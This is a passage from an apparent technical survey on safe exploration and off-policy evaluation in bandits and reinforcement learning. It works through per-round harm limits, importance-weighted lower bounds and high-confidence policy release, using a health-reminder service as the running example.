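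Pessimism adds what Amani and colleagues call the "regret of safety". An ordinary optimistic algorithm can always choose the best action, but a pessimistic one may have to exclude it for a long time. If the best action is below the limit by a known gap, a short exploration phase is enough to add it to the permitted set, and regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. If the best action is exactly at the limit, their bound rises to roughly $T^{2/3}$. For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. This second case arises naturally, for example when more frequent reminders bring both more bookings and more complaints, so the best permitted frequency is the one that just meets the limit. Moradipari and colleagues later described a modified algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}\ln T$ for the same kind of constraint.

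Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, SEGE, explores by mixing a safe action with a small proportion $\rho$ of a random one, for example by moving the reminder frequency slightly away from its usual value. They choose $\rho$ so that the mixture stays above the threshold even if the random part turns out as badly as possible. SEGE switches to the action with the highest estimated reward only when that action's lower bound is above the threshold and the data so far are informative enough.

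A simulation of 250 runs compared SEGE with CLUCB, the linear algorithm with a cumulative limit. The baseline had an expected reward of 2.24, and the threshold was 80% of that. SEGE stayed above the threshold in every round of every run, while CLUCB fell below it early on, as its cumulative guarantee allows. SEGE's stricter limit made its regret grow faster than CLUCB's at first, and the growth slowed only later.

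Part of that drawback came from SEGE itself. Its analysis allows for about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds of cautious exploration, which Moradipari and colleagues reduced to about $\ln T$. But when the baseline may be as good as the best action, their bound grows as $1/\alpha^4$, so halving the tolerance $\alpha$ multiplies it by 16. The same change only doubles the bound on the regret added by Conservative UCB's caution. The two bounds count different things in different models, but they suggest that a small tolerance hampers a learner much more when it cannot carry unused tolerance into later rounds.

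*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* extends the per-round reward limit to many related problems at once, such as separate reminder services for a hundred clinics. The algorithm pools the data to learn what the problems have in common, so each one needs less exploration.

### Why the safe action needs slack

A per-round limit applies to the first user, before the learner has any data, so the learner must start with at least one action known to be safe. In the frequency example, arithmetic was enough to identify one. More often, the safe action will be the existing policy.

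The expected harm of this action, $c_0$, must also be below the limit $\tau$. If the existing schedule already led 10% of users to complain, even a slightly higher frequency would break the limit, so the service could never test one. The slack, $\tau - c_0$, determines how far the learner can move away from the safe action.

Pacchiano and colleagues show how this works in an algorithm called LC-LUCB. They assume that the learner can take any action on the straight line between the safe action and another one, such as any frequency between the current one and a higher one. Suppose the best schedule does meet the limit of 0.1, but the learner's pessimistic estimate of its complaint rate, $\tilde c$, is still 0.15. The learner can go only part of the way towards it, namely the fraction

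$$\gamma = \frac{\tau - c_0}{\tilde c - c_0}.$$

The learner can go halfway if the existing schedule has a complaint rate of 0.05, but only one sixth of the way if the rate is 0.09.

Stopping short costs reward, and it also slows learning, because actions close to the safe one reveal little about those further away. LC-LUCB compensates with extra optimism. It widens its margin for rewards by the factor $1 + 2(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$, where $r_0$ is the safe action's expected reward and 1 is the highest reward possible. Permitted actions that the learner knows little about then look so promising that it keeps trying them, and the pessimistic estimates of harm come down as a result. The regret is of order

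$$\left(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\right)d\sqrt{T},$$

up to logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features. With $r_0 = 0.5$ and a limit of 0.1, the factor in brackets is 11 if the existing complaint rate is 0.05, and 51 if it is 0.09. A service that is already close to its limit pays much more for the same guarantee.

Some of this cost is unavoidable. Write $s$ for the slack. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there are problems, given enough rounds, in which its regret is at least about $d\sqrt{T}/59$ and also at least

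$$\frac{1-r_0}{21\,s^2}.$$

With $r_0 = 0.5$, this second bound is about 238 when the slack is 0.01 and less than 10 when it is 0.05. Both values are far below the upper bound, so the true effect of a small slack is known only to within a wide range. It is an open question whether the best possible lower bound includes the squared slack.

The learner does not need the exact slack in advance. If $c_0$ and $r_0$ are unknown, it can first repeat the safe action until it has estimated them well enough. The regret from this period grows with $1/(\tau-c_0)^2$, so it too is largest for a service near its limit.

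### What if the options are separate messages?

In the frequency example, the service learned something about all frequencies from every complaint. Differently worded reminders aren't connected in this way. The service can't learn from sending the old text how many people would complain about a new one, and sending the new one even once might break the limit. It could keep to the limit only by sending the old text forever. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can solve the high-probability version of the problem when the actions are unrelated.

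Their alternative is to limit the expected cost of the random choice between messages, instead of the cost of the message that the service ends up sending. Suppose 5% of users complain about the old text, and it is possible that everyone would complain about the new one. The service may send the new text with probability $p$ as long as

$$0.05(1-p) + p \le 0.1,$$

which gives $p \le 0.053$. About one user in nineteen can therefore receive the new text. As evidence comes in, the worst plausible complaint rate falls and the service can raise $p$. The regret depends on the slack in the same way as before, with $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ messages in place of $d\sqrt{T}$.

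This version makes learning possible by giving up part of the protection. Each user's expected harm is within the limit before the draw, but the one user in nineteen who then gets the new text may be certain to have a reason to complain. Pacchiano and colleagues defend the change by arguing that high-probability limits often make a policy too cautious to be useful.

### What if harm does not rise in a straight line?

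The permitted set in the frequency example is safe only if complaints are proportional to frequency. Suppose 2% of users complain when reminders come every five days, but 30% complain when they come almost daily. The estimate of $\theta$ from data collected at $x = 0.2$ would be about 0.1. Once the upper bound on $\theta$ reached 0.125, the algorithm would permit a frequency of 0.8. At that frequency the complaint rate would be three times the limit, even though the service had followed the method correctly.

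Safe Bayesian optimisation replaces the straight line with a more flexible model, usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings have similar effects. The best-known version is SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015). *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) explains the general method. The learner starts from settings known to be safe and predicts a range for the benefit and a range for the safety of every other setting. These ranges are narrow near settings it has tried and wider further away. The learner adds a setting to the safe set when the pessimistic end of its safety range is acceptable.

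The learner then tries the setting it is most uncertain about, choosing from those in the safe set that might be the best or whose results might enlarge the set. In the example, it would go from 0.2 to perhaps 0.23. If complaints rise gradually, it would detect the increase before it got near 0.8, but a sudden jump could still push them over the limit. Because the safe set grows outwards from its starting point, the learner may never reach a good setting surrounded by unsafe ones.

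Khezeli and Bitar, like Amani and colleagues, point out that the SafeOpt algorithms of the time had guarantees of finding a good setting but no bounds on regret. Those algorithms therefore suit tuning a machine over a limited number of trials better than running a service in which every round affects a customer.

A later variant by Zhang and colleagues (2024) does not need the model to be right. It counts how often the learner has broken the safety condition and widens the ranges when this happens too often, to keep the share of violations over the whole run below a level set by the user. With a level of 1%, up to 10 of 1,000 patients could receive a treatment that breaks the condition, and the method does not limit how severe those violations are.

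Avery and colleagues adapt this variant to cases where safety means doing no worse than the standard treatment would have done. Each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody can observe that comparison directly. Avery and colleagues instead use earlier patients' records to compute a value that the outcome under standard treatment would exceed only with a small probability $\epsilon$. The new treatment counts as safe for a patient if the result is no more than a chosen amount below this value. Because the value can be wrong, they lower the permitted share of violations to compensate. They tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, so its performance on patients is unknown.

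### Per-round limits and total budgets

A per-round limit puts no separate cap on the total. If the service keeps every user's complaint probability at 0.1 and has a million users, it can expect

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.1 = 100{,}000$$

complaints without ever breaking its limit. An operator who finds that number unacceptable has to choose a lower limit per round or restrict the total as well.

Bandits with knapsacks limit the total harm across all rounds. Each action uses up a random amount of a fixed budget, and the learner tries to maximize its reward before the budget runs out. For a million users, a budget of 100,000 complaints would allow the same total harm as the per-round limit of 0.1, but all the complaints could come from the first 100,000 users.

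This freedom can also be useful. Suppose half of the users have a high risk of disease and benefit greatly from frequent reminders, while the other half hardly benefit. With a total budget, the service could send no reminders to the second half and remind the first half so often that 20% of them complained. The total would again be 100,000 complaints, but with many more useful check-ups. A per-round limit of 0.1 forbids this plan, however large the benefit. Such a limit suits harms that nobody should have to bear for the sake of others, while a budget suits harms that an operator may reasonably trade against each other, such as mild annoyance or money spent.

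Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, study a compromise for problems in which each user goes through several steps. The limit applies at every step, and they add up only the amounts by which the learner exceeds it, so a very safe step cannot cancel out an unsafe one. An action must meet the limit, and every situation it could lead to must also have a safe way to continue. Otherwise the learner could meet the limit at one step and have no safe options at a later one.

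One algorithm does not need to know a safe policy in advance, but its guarantee is weaker because the learner breaks the limit while it explores. The total excess grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound is about ten times as large for a hundred times as many episodes. The excess grows far more slowly if every action that exceeds the limit does so by at least a fixed margin. The average excess per user therefore shrinks towards zero, but the guarantee does not protect early users individually.

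### Expected harm and the harm a user suffers

Moradipari and colleagues' constraint keeps the expected effect of each treatment close to that of the baseline. This is weaker than their claim that it keeps experimentation from harming any single patient's health, because a treatment with a good average effect can still seriously harm one patient.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the realised cost instead, meaning the harm that actually occurs. In each round, this cost must stay at or below $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They have cases like drug dosing in mind, where a higher dose raises both the average side effect and the variation between patients. If $g$ is the strength of the dose on a scale from 0 to 1, $c$ the expected side effect at full strength and $\kappa$ a bound on the size of the random variation, it is enough that

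$$g\left(c + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau.$$

Suppose $c = 0.3$, $\kappa = 0.2$ and the limit is 0.1. A limit on the expected side effect permits a dose of up to 1/3. At that dose, the average side effect equals the limit, so if the variation is symmetric, half of the patients exceed it. A limit on the realised side effect with $\delta = 0.01$ permits a dose of only up to 0.11.

The algorithm resembles the earlier ones. It estimates $c$ from the patient's characteristics, assumes the worst plausible value and chooses the permitted dose that looks best. It needs no separate safe action, because a dose of zero causes no side effects in this model. The model covers only harm from the drug, however, and an untreated patient may get worse.

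In simulations of 10,000 rounds with limits from 0.1 to 1, this algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. An algorithm that limited only the expected harm exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds, most often when the limit was strict. Dragazis and Pacchiano also tested their algorithm on measurements from lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose and temperature as the harm. They fitted a linear model to half of the data and treated it as the truth, so the test could not show what happens when the model is wrong. They leave trials of drug dosing to future work.

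Their regret bound is of order $d\sqrt{T}$ and does not depend on $\delta$, but it compares the learner only with the best policy that obeys the same limit. In the dosing example, that policy also has to reduce the dose from 0.33 to 0.11, so regret does not include the two thirds of the expected benefit that patients lose.

The error probability again applies to each round separately. With $\delta = 0.01$, up to 10,000 of a million patients could exceed the limit. For a 95% chance that no patient exceeds it, $\delta$ would have to be 0.00000005, which lowers the permitted dose from 0.11 to about 0.07. The dose falls so little only because the model assumes extreme reactions are very rare.

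When a harm either happens or doesn't, a limit on realised cost amounts to a much stricter limit on expected cost. In the message service, the realised cost is 1 if a user complains and 0 otherwise, so keeping it below 0.1 means having no complaint. With $\delta = 0.01$, the probability of a complaint can be at most 1%. If the upper bound on $\theta$ is 0.35, the service would have to go from two reminders a week to one every five weeks.

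## How can logged data show whether a new policy is worse?

The algorithms above learn about a new message by sending it to people. A service that has already varied its messages can often learn from its records instead, without exposing anyone else. This is called off-policy evaluation, and the policy that produced the records is called the logging policy. To show that a new policy is no worse than the baseline, the service needs a lower confidence bound on its performance as well as an estimate.

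### Why raw logs mislead

The simplest approach, comparing the success rates of the messages in the log, goes wrong if different kinds of users received different messages. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives a medical example. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery succeeded more often for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors had mostly used it on small stones, which are easier to treat either way.

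The same reversal appeared in advertising data from the search engine Bing. Users clicked on the second advertisement on 7.5% of pages where the system predicted many clicks on the first, and on 6.2% of other pages. A popular first advertisement therefore seemed to help the second. But when Bottou and colleagues split the pages by how many clicks the system predicted for the second advertisement, that advertisement got fewer clicks in both groups when the first was popular. The reversal probably occurred because people who want to buy something click more on every advertisement. Another, unrecorded factor could reverse the conclusion again.

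Random selection removes this problem. If the logging policy randomly selects who gets the new message, those users do not differ systematically from the rest, even in ways the service doesn't know about. The probability of selection can vary from user to user, as long as the service records it.

### How importance weighting works

For each user $i$, the log must contain the information the policy saw ($x_i$), the message it sent ($a_i$), the outcome ($r_i$) and the probability $\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)$ with which the logging policy chose that message. The importance weight compares this probability with the one under the new policy $\pi$, and the estimate is the average weighted outcome:

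$$w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)},\qquad \hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i r_i.$$

Writing $\mu(a,x)$ for the success rate of message $a$ among users with information $x$, the expected weighted outcome for such a user is

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mu(a,x)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(a,x).$$

The logging probabilities cancel, which leaves the new policy's true success rate for these users. The estimate is therefore unbiased, or right on average. The cancellation requires overlap, which means that $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ must be above zero wherever $\pi(a\mid x)$ is.

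In the kidney-stone data, 24% of patients with small stones had surgery, compared with 77% of those with large stones. Weighting by these frequencies swaps the two overall success rates, giving 83% for surgery and 78% for the other procedure. This correction assumes that nothing else influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery. A service does not need that assumption if its own software chooses at random.

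Evaluating a new policy from logged data requires several assumptions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) assumes that the mix of users stays the same and that each outcome depends only on what that user received. The second assumption may fail on a social platform, where users influence each other. The recorded probabilities must also be correct. If a bug sent a message to 12% of users while the log said 10%, a true success rate of 0.56 would be estimated as 0.67.

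### From an estimate to a lower bound

Suppose the service sent a new message to a random 10% of users, 56% of whom booked a check-up. The candidate policy would send this message to everyone. Each user who received it has a weight of $1/0.1=10$, and everyone else has a weight of zero. With 1,000 records, 100 users received the message and 56 of them booked, so

$$\hat V=\frac{56\times10}{1{,}000}=0.56.$$

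Each weighted outcome is either 10 or 0, so the outcomes vary widely. Their standard deviation is $s=\sqrt{0.1\times0.56\times10^2-0.56^2}\approx2.30$. If their average is roughly normally distributed, a one-sided 95% lower bound is

$$L\approx\hat V-1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

This gives 0.44 for 1,000 records and 0.52 for 10,000. Only the larger log shows that the new message beats the baseline of 0.5.

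The log contains less information about the candidate than its number of records suggests. A common measure of that information is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is 100 for the smaller log and 1,000 for the larger. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests whether this measure can rank evaluations by risk before anyone relies on them.

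The service would need about 600 records to raise the bound to 0.5 if half of the users had received the new message, 4,000 if a tenth had, and 42,000 if one in a hundred had. About 300, 400 and 420 people would receive the untested message in these three cases. Sending it to a smaller share of users therefore spreads the exposure over a longer period without reducing it.

When there are many possible messages, it matters more which ones the logging policy tries. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 items to recommend and a candidate policy that picked among the ten best. A logging policy that tried only the ten items with the highest rough estimates gave as accurate a result from 1,000 records as one that tried every item equally often gave from 100,000. The risk is that a later candidate may choose items the narrower policy never tried. Douglas and colleagues show that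 trying every item equally often gives the best worst-case protection when nothing is known about the candidates or the rewards.

### Getting more from the same log

Part of the uncertainty in the example comes from chance in how many users received the new message. If 110 of the 1,000 had received it and 62 of them had booked, the estimate would have been 0.62, although the share who booked was still 56%. The self-normalised estimator removes this effect by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

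$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The standard deviation falls from 2.30 to about 1.57, and one lower bound rises from 0.44 to 0.48 and the other from 0.52 to 0.53. The service now needs about 1,850 records instead of 4,000 to show that the new message beats the baseline.

Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias in small samples. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that user's outcome, which reflects the logging policy. As the log grows, the estimate moves towards the new policy's value. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, point out that this bias makes a lower bound too high when the logging policy is better than the new one. They consider the bias harmless if the only question is whether the new policy beats the logging policy, because an estimate pulled towards the logging policy's value should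 still not exceed it.

Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to predict outcomes. Suppose a model predicts a success rate $\hat R(x,a)$ for each kind of user and message. Its prediction for the new policy is $\hat V(x)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\hat R(x,a)$, averaged over users. This average changes little from sample to sample, but it is wrong if the model is wrong. The log shows by how much the predictions missed, and importance weighting converts these misses into an estimate of the error under the new policy. Adding the two parts gives the doubly robust estimator:

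$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(x_i)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat R(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the model predicts that 90% of users will book after the new message. The weighted correction is $0.56-0.90=-0.34$ on average, which brings the estimate back to 0.56. Jiang and Li (2016) explain in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the estimator stays unbiased however poor the predictions are, provided that the logging probabilities are known and neither the predictions nor the new policy depend on the records used in the formula. The estimator is called doubly robust because, when the service must also estimate the logging probabilities, the bias disappears in large samples if either those estimates or the predictions rest on a correct model.

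Good predictions reduce the uncertainty further. With 1,000 records, even guessing 0.5 for every user raises the lower bound to 0.48. Suppose there are equal numbers of younger and older users, and the new message works for 90% of the younger users and 22% of the older ones. A model that predicted both rates correctly would raise the bound to 0.498, just below the baseline. The remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in how individual users respond, which no model can remove.

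The condition about separate records is easy to break by accident. If twenty new messages each had a true success rate of 50% and were each sent to 50 users, the one that did best in the log would appear to succeed about 63% of the time. A service that picks this message and evaluates it on the same log will probably see an improvement that does not exist. It can avoid this by choosing the message using one part of the log and evaluating it on the rest, as a release test does.

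### Three ways to form the bound

Concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's don't rely on the normal approximation used in the bounds so far, but they can require far more data. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted outcome, so with weights of up to 10, the service would need about 42,000 records instead of 4,000.

The problem becomes extreme when the largest possible weight is far above any weight in the log. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used 100,000 simulated attempts to drive an underpowered car up a hill, a standard test problem, with scores between 0 and 1. The average weighted score was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the theoretical maximum was about 2.5 billion, so Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5.8 million.

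Their solution is to cap each weighted score $X_i$ at a constant $c$. Because the scores are never negative, capping can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also valid for the true one. Writing $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$ and $s_Y^2$ for the sample variance of the capped scores, the bound is

$$L=\bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The method uses a small part of the data to choose $c$ and the rest to compute the bound. For the car, this gave a bound of 0.154. For the message service, with $c=10$, 10,000 records give a bound of 0.49, and it takes about 13,600 to reach 0.5.

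Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compared this inequality with two approximate methods in a second paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed. The bootstrap resamples the recorded data many times and measures how much the estimate varies between samples. They used a version called BCa, which also corrects for skewed data. To imitate importance-weighted results, they drew between 20 and 2,000 values from a distribution with a long upper tail, computed a 95% lower bound and checked whether it was above the true mean. They repeated this 100,000 times.

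| Method | What it assumes about the weighted outcomes | How often the bound was too high (5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | They are never negative | Never |
| t-test | Their average is normally distributed | Less than 5% in small samples, approaching 5% in large ones |
| Bootstrap (BCa) | The sample is representative of the distribution | About 5% at every sample size |

All three methods also assume independent records and correct logging probabilities. The t-test was conservative in small samples, but this isn't guaranteed, and Thomas and colleagues warn that both approximate methods can exceed the allowed error rate for other distributions. The simulated distribution also had a fairly mild tail, with a standard deviation 0.7 times the mean, compared with about four times the mean in the message example. The bootstrap may not perform as well on logs with a few very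 large weights.

Even the improved inequality needs a lot of data when successes are rare. In their first paper, Thomas and colleagues tested it on a simulator built from the records of a large company's website, where a policy chose advertisements for each user up to twenty times. The new policy averaged 0.086 clicks per user and the old one 0.0765. They needed the records of two million users to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better.

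A service that keeps checking its log as it grows needs a confidence sequence instead of these single-check bounds.

### When the log contains no relevant cases

Suppose the service never sent the new message to users over 70, who make up a fifth of the total. Among everyone else, 56% of those who received it booked. The weighted estimate for sending it to everyone is

$$0.8\times0.56=0.448,$$

because the log contains no outcomes for older users and the formula in effect counts them as zero. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.448, if no older user would book, to 0.648, if all of them would. A million more records from the same logging policy would not show whether it is above 0.5.

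The lower bound remains valid despite the underestimate. Thomas and colleagues prove that missing overlap can only lower the expected estimate, as long as rewards are never negative. Self-normalising removes this protection. The weights here average 0.8 instead of 1, and dividing by their sum brings the estimate back up to 0.56, as if older users responded like everyone else. An average weight well below 1 is therefore a warning that overlap may have failed.

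The error reverses when the service estimates a harm, such as how many users would complain, because the same gap then makes the new message look safer than it is. Hanna and colleagues found a related problem in their tests. Weighted scores gave overconfident lower bounds until they rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1, which made zero the worst possible result. A service worried about complaints can do something similar by estimating the share of users who do not complain, so that missing outcomes count as complaints.

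If the logging probabilities are unknown, as when the records come from doctors' decisions, the service must estimate them before it can compute the weights. In such cases, Hanna and colleagues recommend using a model of how people respond, although its predictions for untried actions rest on assumptions that the service cannot check against the data.

### Why long sequences are harder

The same difficulty arises gradually when a policy makes many decisions about each user. The weight of a whole sequence of $H$ decisions is the product of the weights of the individual decisions:

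$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the user's situation at step $t$. Suppose a user receives twenty reminders in a year, the logging policy tosses a coin each time between a plain and a friendly wording, and the new policy always uses the friendly one. Every friendly reminder has a weight of two, so a user who received twenty of them has a weight of

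$$2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576.$$

Anyone who received even one plain reminder has a weight of zero. In a log of a million users, there is a 39% chance that nobody received the right sequence, in which case the estimate is zero. If exactly one user received it and then booked, the estimate is slightly above 1, even though a success rate cannot exceed 1.

The problem is much milder when the new policy stays close to the logging policy. If the new policy used the friendly wording 60% of the time, the effective sample size would be about 456,000 out of a million. At 75%, it would be about 11,500.

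A simple improvement is to weight each reward only by the decisions up to that point, so that a booking after the third reminder has a weight of at most eight. Jiang and Li also extend the doubly robust estimator to sequences. Working backwards from the last step, with $D_{H+1}=0$, they compute

$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the weight of the decision at step $t$, $\hat Q$ predicts the total reward from there on after a given action, and $\hat V$ is its average under the new policy. At each step the estimator corrects a prediction with the observed result, as it does for a single decision.

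This removes only some of the uncertainty. Jiang and Li prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the whole history may affect what happens next. Their estimator reaches this limit if its predictions are perfect. Suppose that users book, if at all, only after the twentieth reminder, and that half of them would book under the new policy. Without an assumption about how users behave, any unbiased method would need the records of about 290 million users to estimate the booking rate with a standard error of 0.03.

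### What the remedies assume

One possible assumption is that a user's present situation contains everything relevant from the past. If all that matters is whether the user still reads the reminders, the service does not need to match whole sequences. It can compare how often users are in each situation under the two policies. Writing $d_\pi(s)$ and $d_{\pi_0}(s)$ for these frequencies, the weight of a single decision becomes

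$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi_0}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)},$$

which contains no long product. The difficulty is that nobody has observed $d_\pi$, so it has to come from the logged changes between situations.

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) constructs confidence intervals in this way without needing the logging probabilities. In two simulated navigation problems, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended and were narrower than those based on sequence weights. They were less reliable for a simulated robot arm, probably because the optimisation did not find the exact solution. The method treats the logged changes between situations as independent samples and requires functions flexible enough to represent the new policy's long-term rewards.

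Wang, Gao and Zha (2020) argue in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the independence assumption rarely holds, because a log usually consists of a limited number of connected histories. Their method instead finds the worst result among all environments within a chosen distance of the recorded one. This can also allow for a limited change in users after the data were recorded, but the operator has to decide how large that change could be. Their analysis still requires overlap and a finite number of situations, and, like the proof for CUCRL2, it does not cover permanent damage.

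A learned model of users' responses can replace weights. The service simulates the new policy in the model and uses the bootstrap to see how much the result depends on the particular data. In tests by Hanna and colleagues, this often gave useful bounds from far less data than weighting did. But if the true behaviour is outside the class of models considered, the estimate settles on a wrong value even as data accumulate. In one of their tests, a wrong model made the lower bound too low, which is safe, but they warn that it can also make the bound too high. Their alternative combines a model with self-normalised weights, so that the errors caused by a wrong model shrink as the log grows.

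A more recent idea is to enlarge the log with synthetic histories from a generative model. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, show that simply pooling them with the real ones is dangerous. Their method DR-PPI uses half of the real data to train the model, then simulates $N$ users under the new policy. The $m$ real histories in the other half serve to correct the result:

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde J_i+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(w_jJ_j-\bar J_j\big).$$

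Here $\tilde J_i$ is the total reward of a simulated user, $J_j$ is the total reward of real user $j$, and $\bar J_j$ is the average simulated reward for users who start in the same situation as real user $j$. The halves then swap roles, and the final estimate averages the two results. In large samples, the interval is valid even if the generative model is wrong, provided there is overlap and the rewards and weights are bounded.

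Tests of the method used three simulators and a set of hospital records. The table shows the widths of the 95% intervals. The intervals based on real data alone, and those based on pooled real and synthetic data, use ordinary importance weighting with the bootstrap.

| Test | Real data only | Real and synthetic data pooled | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock control | 1,982 | 50, missed the true value | 1,918 |
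| Sepsis treatment | 1.48 | 0.007, missed the true value | 1.19 |
| Simulated running robot | 272 | 142, missed the true value | 282 |
| Potassium treatment in hospital | 1.09 | 0.007, missed the true value | 1.19 |

Pooling produced narrow intervals around the wrong value. DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of trials, though these rates are rough because each test had only 25 or 50 trials. The synthetic data made the intervals noticeably narrower only for sepsis. For the hospital records, the interval was 1.19 wide for a true value of 0.746, so it would hardly help anyone choose a treatment.

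The small gain is understandable because the correction still multiplies real outcomes by the weights of whole sequences. Mandyam and colleagues cap very large weights to keep the intervals usable, but their proofs do not account for the bias this causes. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) notes that capping makes an estimate more stable but no longer exactly unbiased. Mandyam and colleagues suggest a cap of $\sqrt n$, which is 1,000 for a log of a million users. In the example of twenty reminders, this cap would reduce the weight from about a million to 1,000, and the expected estimate to about a thousandth of the true value.

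A second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for users who start in a particular situation, such as patients at the same stage of a disease. It measures how far simulated results differ from real ones and reweights these differences to fit the new policy. It also assumes that similar people receive similar treatment and respond similarly. Its intervals were meant to contain the true value in 95% of trials and did so in 92% to 98%.

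Both methods depend on accurate logging probabilities. In one version of the stock-control test, the logging policy chose each of eleven actions with probability 0.091. When the assumed probabilities were off by 0.01 for ten of those actions, CP-Gen's intervals contained the true value in 84% of trials instead of 98%, and DR-PPI's in 90% instead of 96%.

DR-PPI does not always help, so Mandyam and colleagues suggest computing its interval alongside the one from real data and using the narrower of the two. This can weaken the guarantee. If each interval misses the true value 5% of the time, the narrower one could miss it up to 10% of the time. To keep the 5% limit, a service would have to compute both intervals at 97.5% confidence.

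## How is an update approved or refused before release?

A service can decide whether to release a new policy by setting a performance threshold in advance and releasing the policy only if a lower bound on its performance reaches that threshold. Mistakes at this stage can go uncorrected for a long time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points out that many learning systems run on large numbers of devices that nobody can patch quickly, and that the outcome of a medical treatment may take years to appear. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes the same concern at the software company Adobe, and says that a company should never release a recommendation policy that will earn fewer clicks per customer over time than the one it replaces.

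### One candidate, one test

Thomas and colleagues set out a procedure for this in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The operator chooses a performance threshold, for example the old policy's performance, and an error probability $\delta$. The method then takes four steps:

1. It puts a fifth of the logged records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It uses the training set to find a single candidate policy.
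3. It computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. If the bound reaches the threshold, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in place.

The probability that the method returns a policy below the threshold is at most $\delta$.

The search in step 2 looks for a candidate that is likely to pass. For each policy, it uses the training set to predict the lower bound that a test set of the actual size would give. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated performance among those predicted to pass. If none are, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound. In the message service, a new message that only 1% of users have received would have a very wide margin, so the search might choose a message with more records and a slightly lower estimated success rate.

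With few records, the search may settle on a policy that did well in the training set by luck and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this risk by searching only among mixtures of the old policy $\pi_0$ and some other policy $\pi$:

$$\lambda\,\pi(a\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_0(a\mid x).$$

If the old policy sends a message to 40% of users, then with $\lambda=0.5$ the new policy can send it to between 20% and 70%. The method chooses $\lambda$ by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the training set and checking the result on it.

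Why test only one candidate? Suppose the service tests two bad candidates on the same records and releases whichever passes. It makes an error if either passes, so the error probability can be as high as $2\delta$. With twenty candidates, all slightly worse than the old policy, and $\delta=0.05$, the chance of releasing one of them could reach

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

even if the errors were independent. Choosing the candidate on separate records avoids this, as described above. An analyst can still break the rule without noticing, for instance by adjusting a candidate that has failed and testing it again on the same records.

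A service that wants to test several candidates can divide $\delta$ among them (the Bonferroni correction). If $\delta$ is 5% and there are twenty candidates, each gets an error probability of 0.25%. With the normal approximation, the multiplier in the margin rises from 1.645 to 2.807, so the service needs 2.9 times as many records to confirm the same improvement. If the service instead sets aside a fifth of its data to choose one candidate, it needs only 1.25 times as many records, but it depends on that fifth being enough to pick a good one.

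### "Safe" and "semi-safe" tests

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if its guarantee assumes only a standard model of the environment, including stationarity. Their safe version computes the bound with the concentration inequality described above. The semi-safe versions use the t-test or the bootstrap, each of which adds an assumption that is reasonable but not strictly true.

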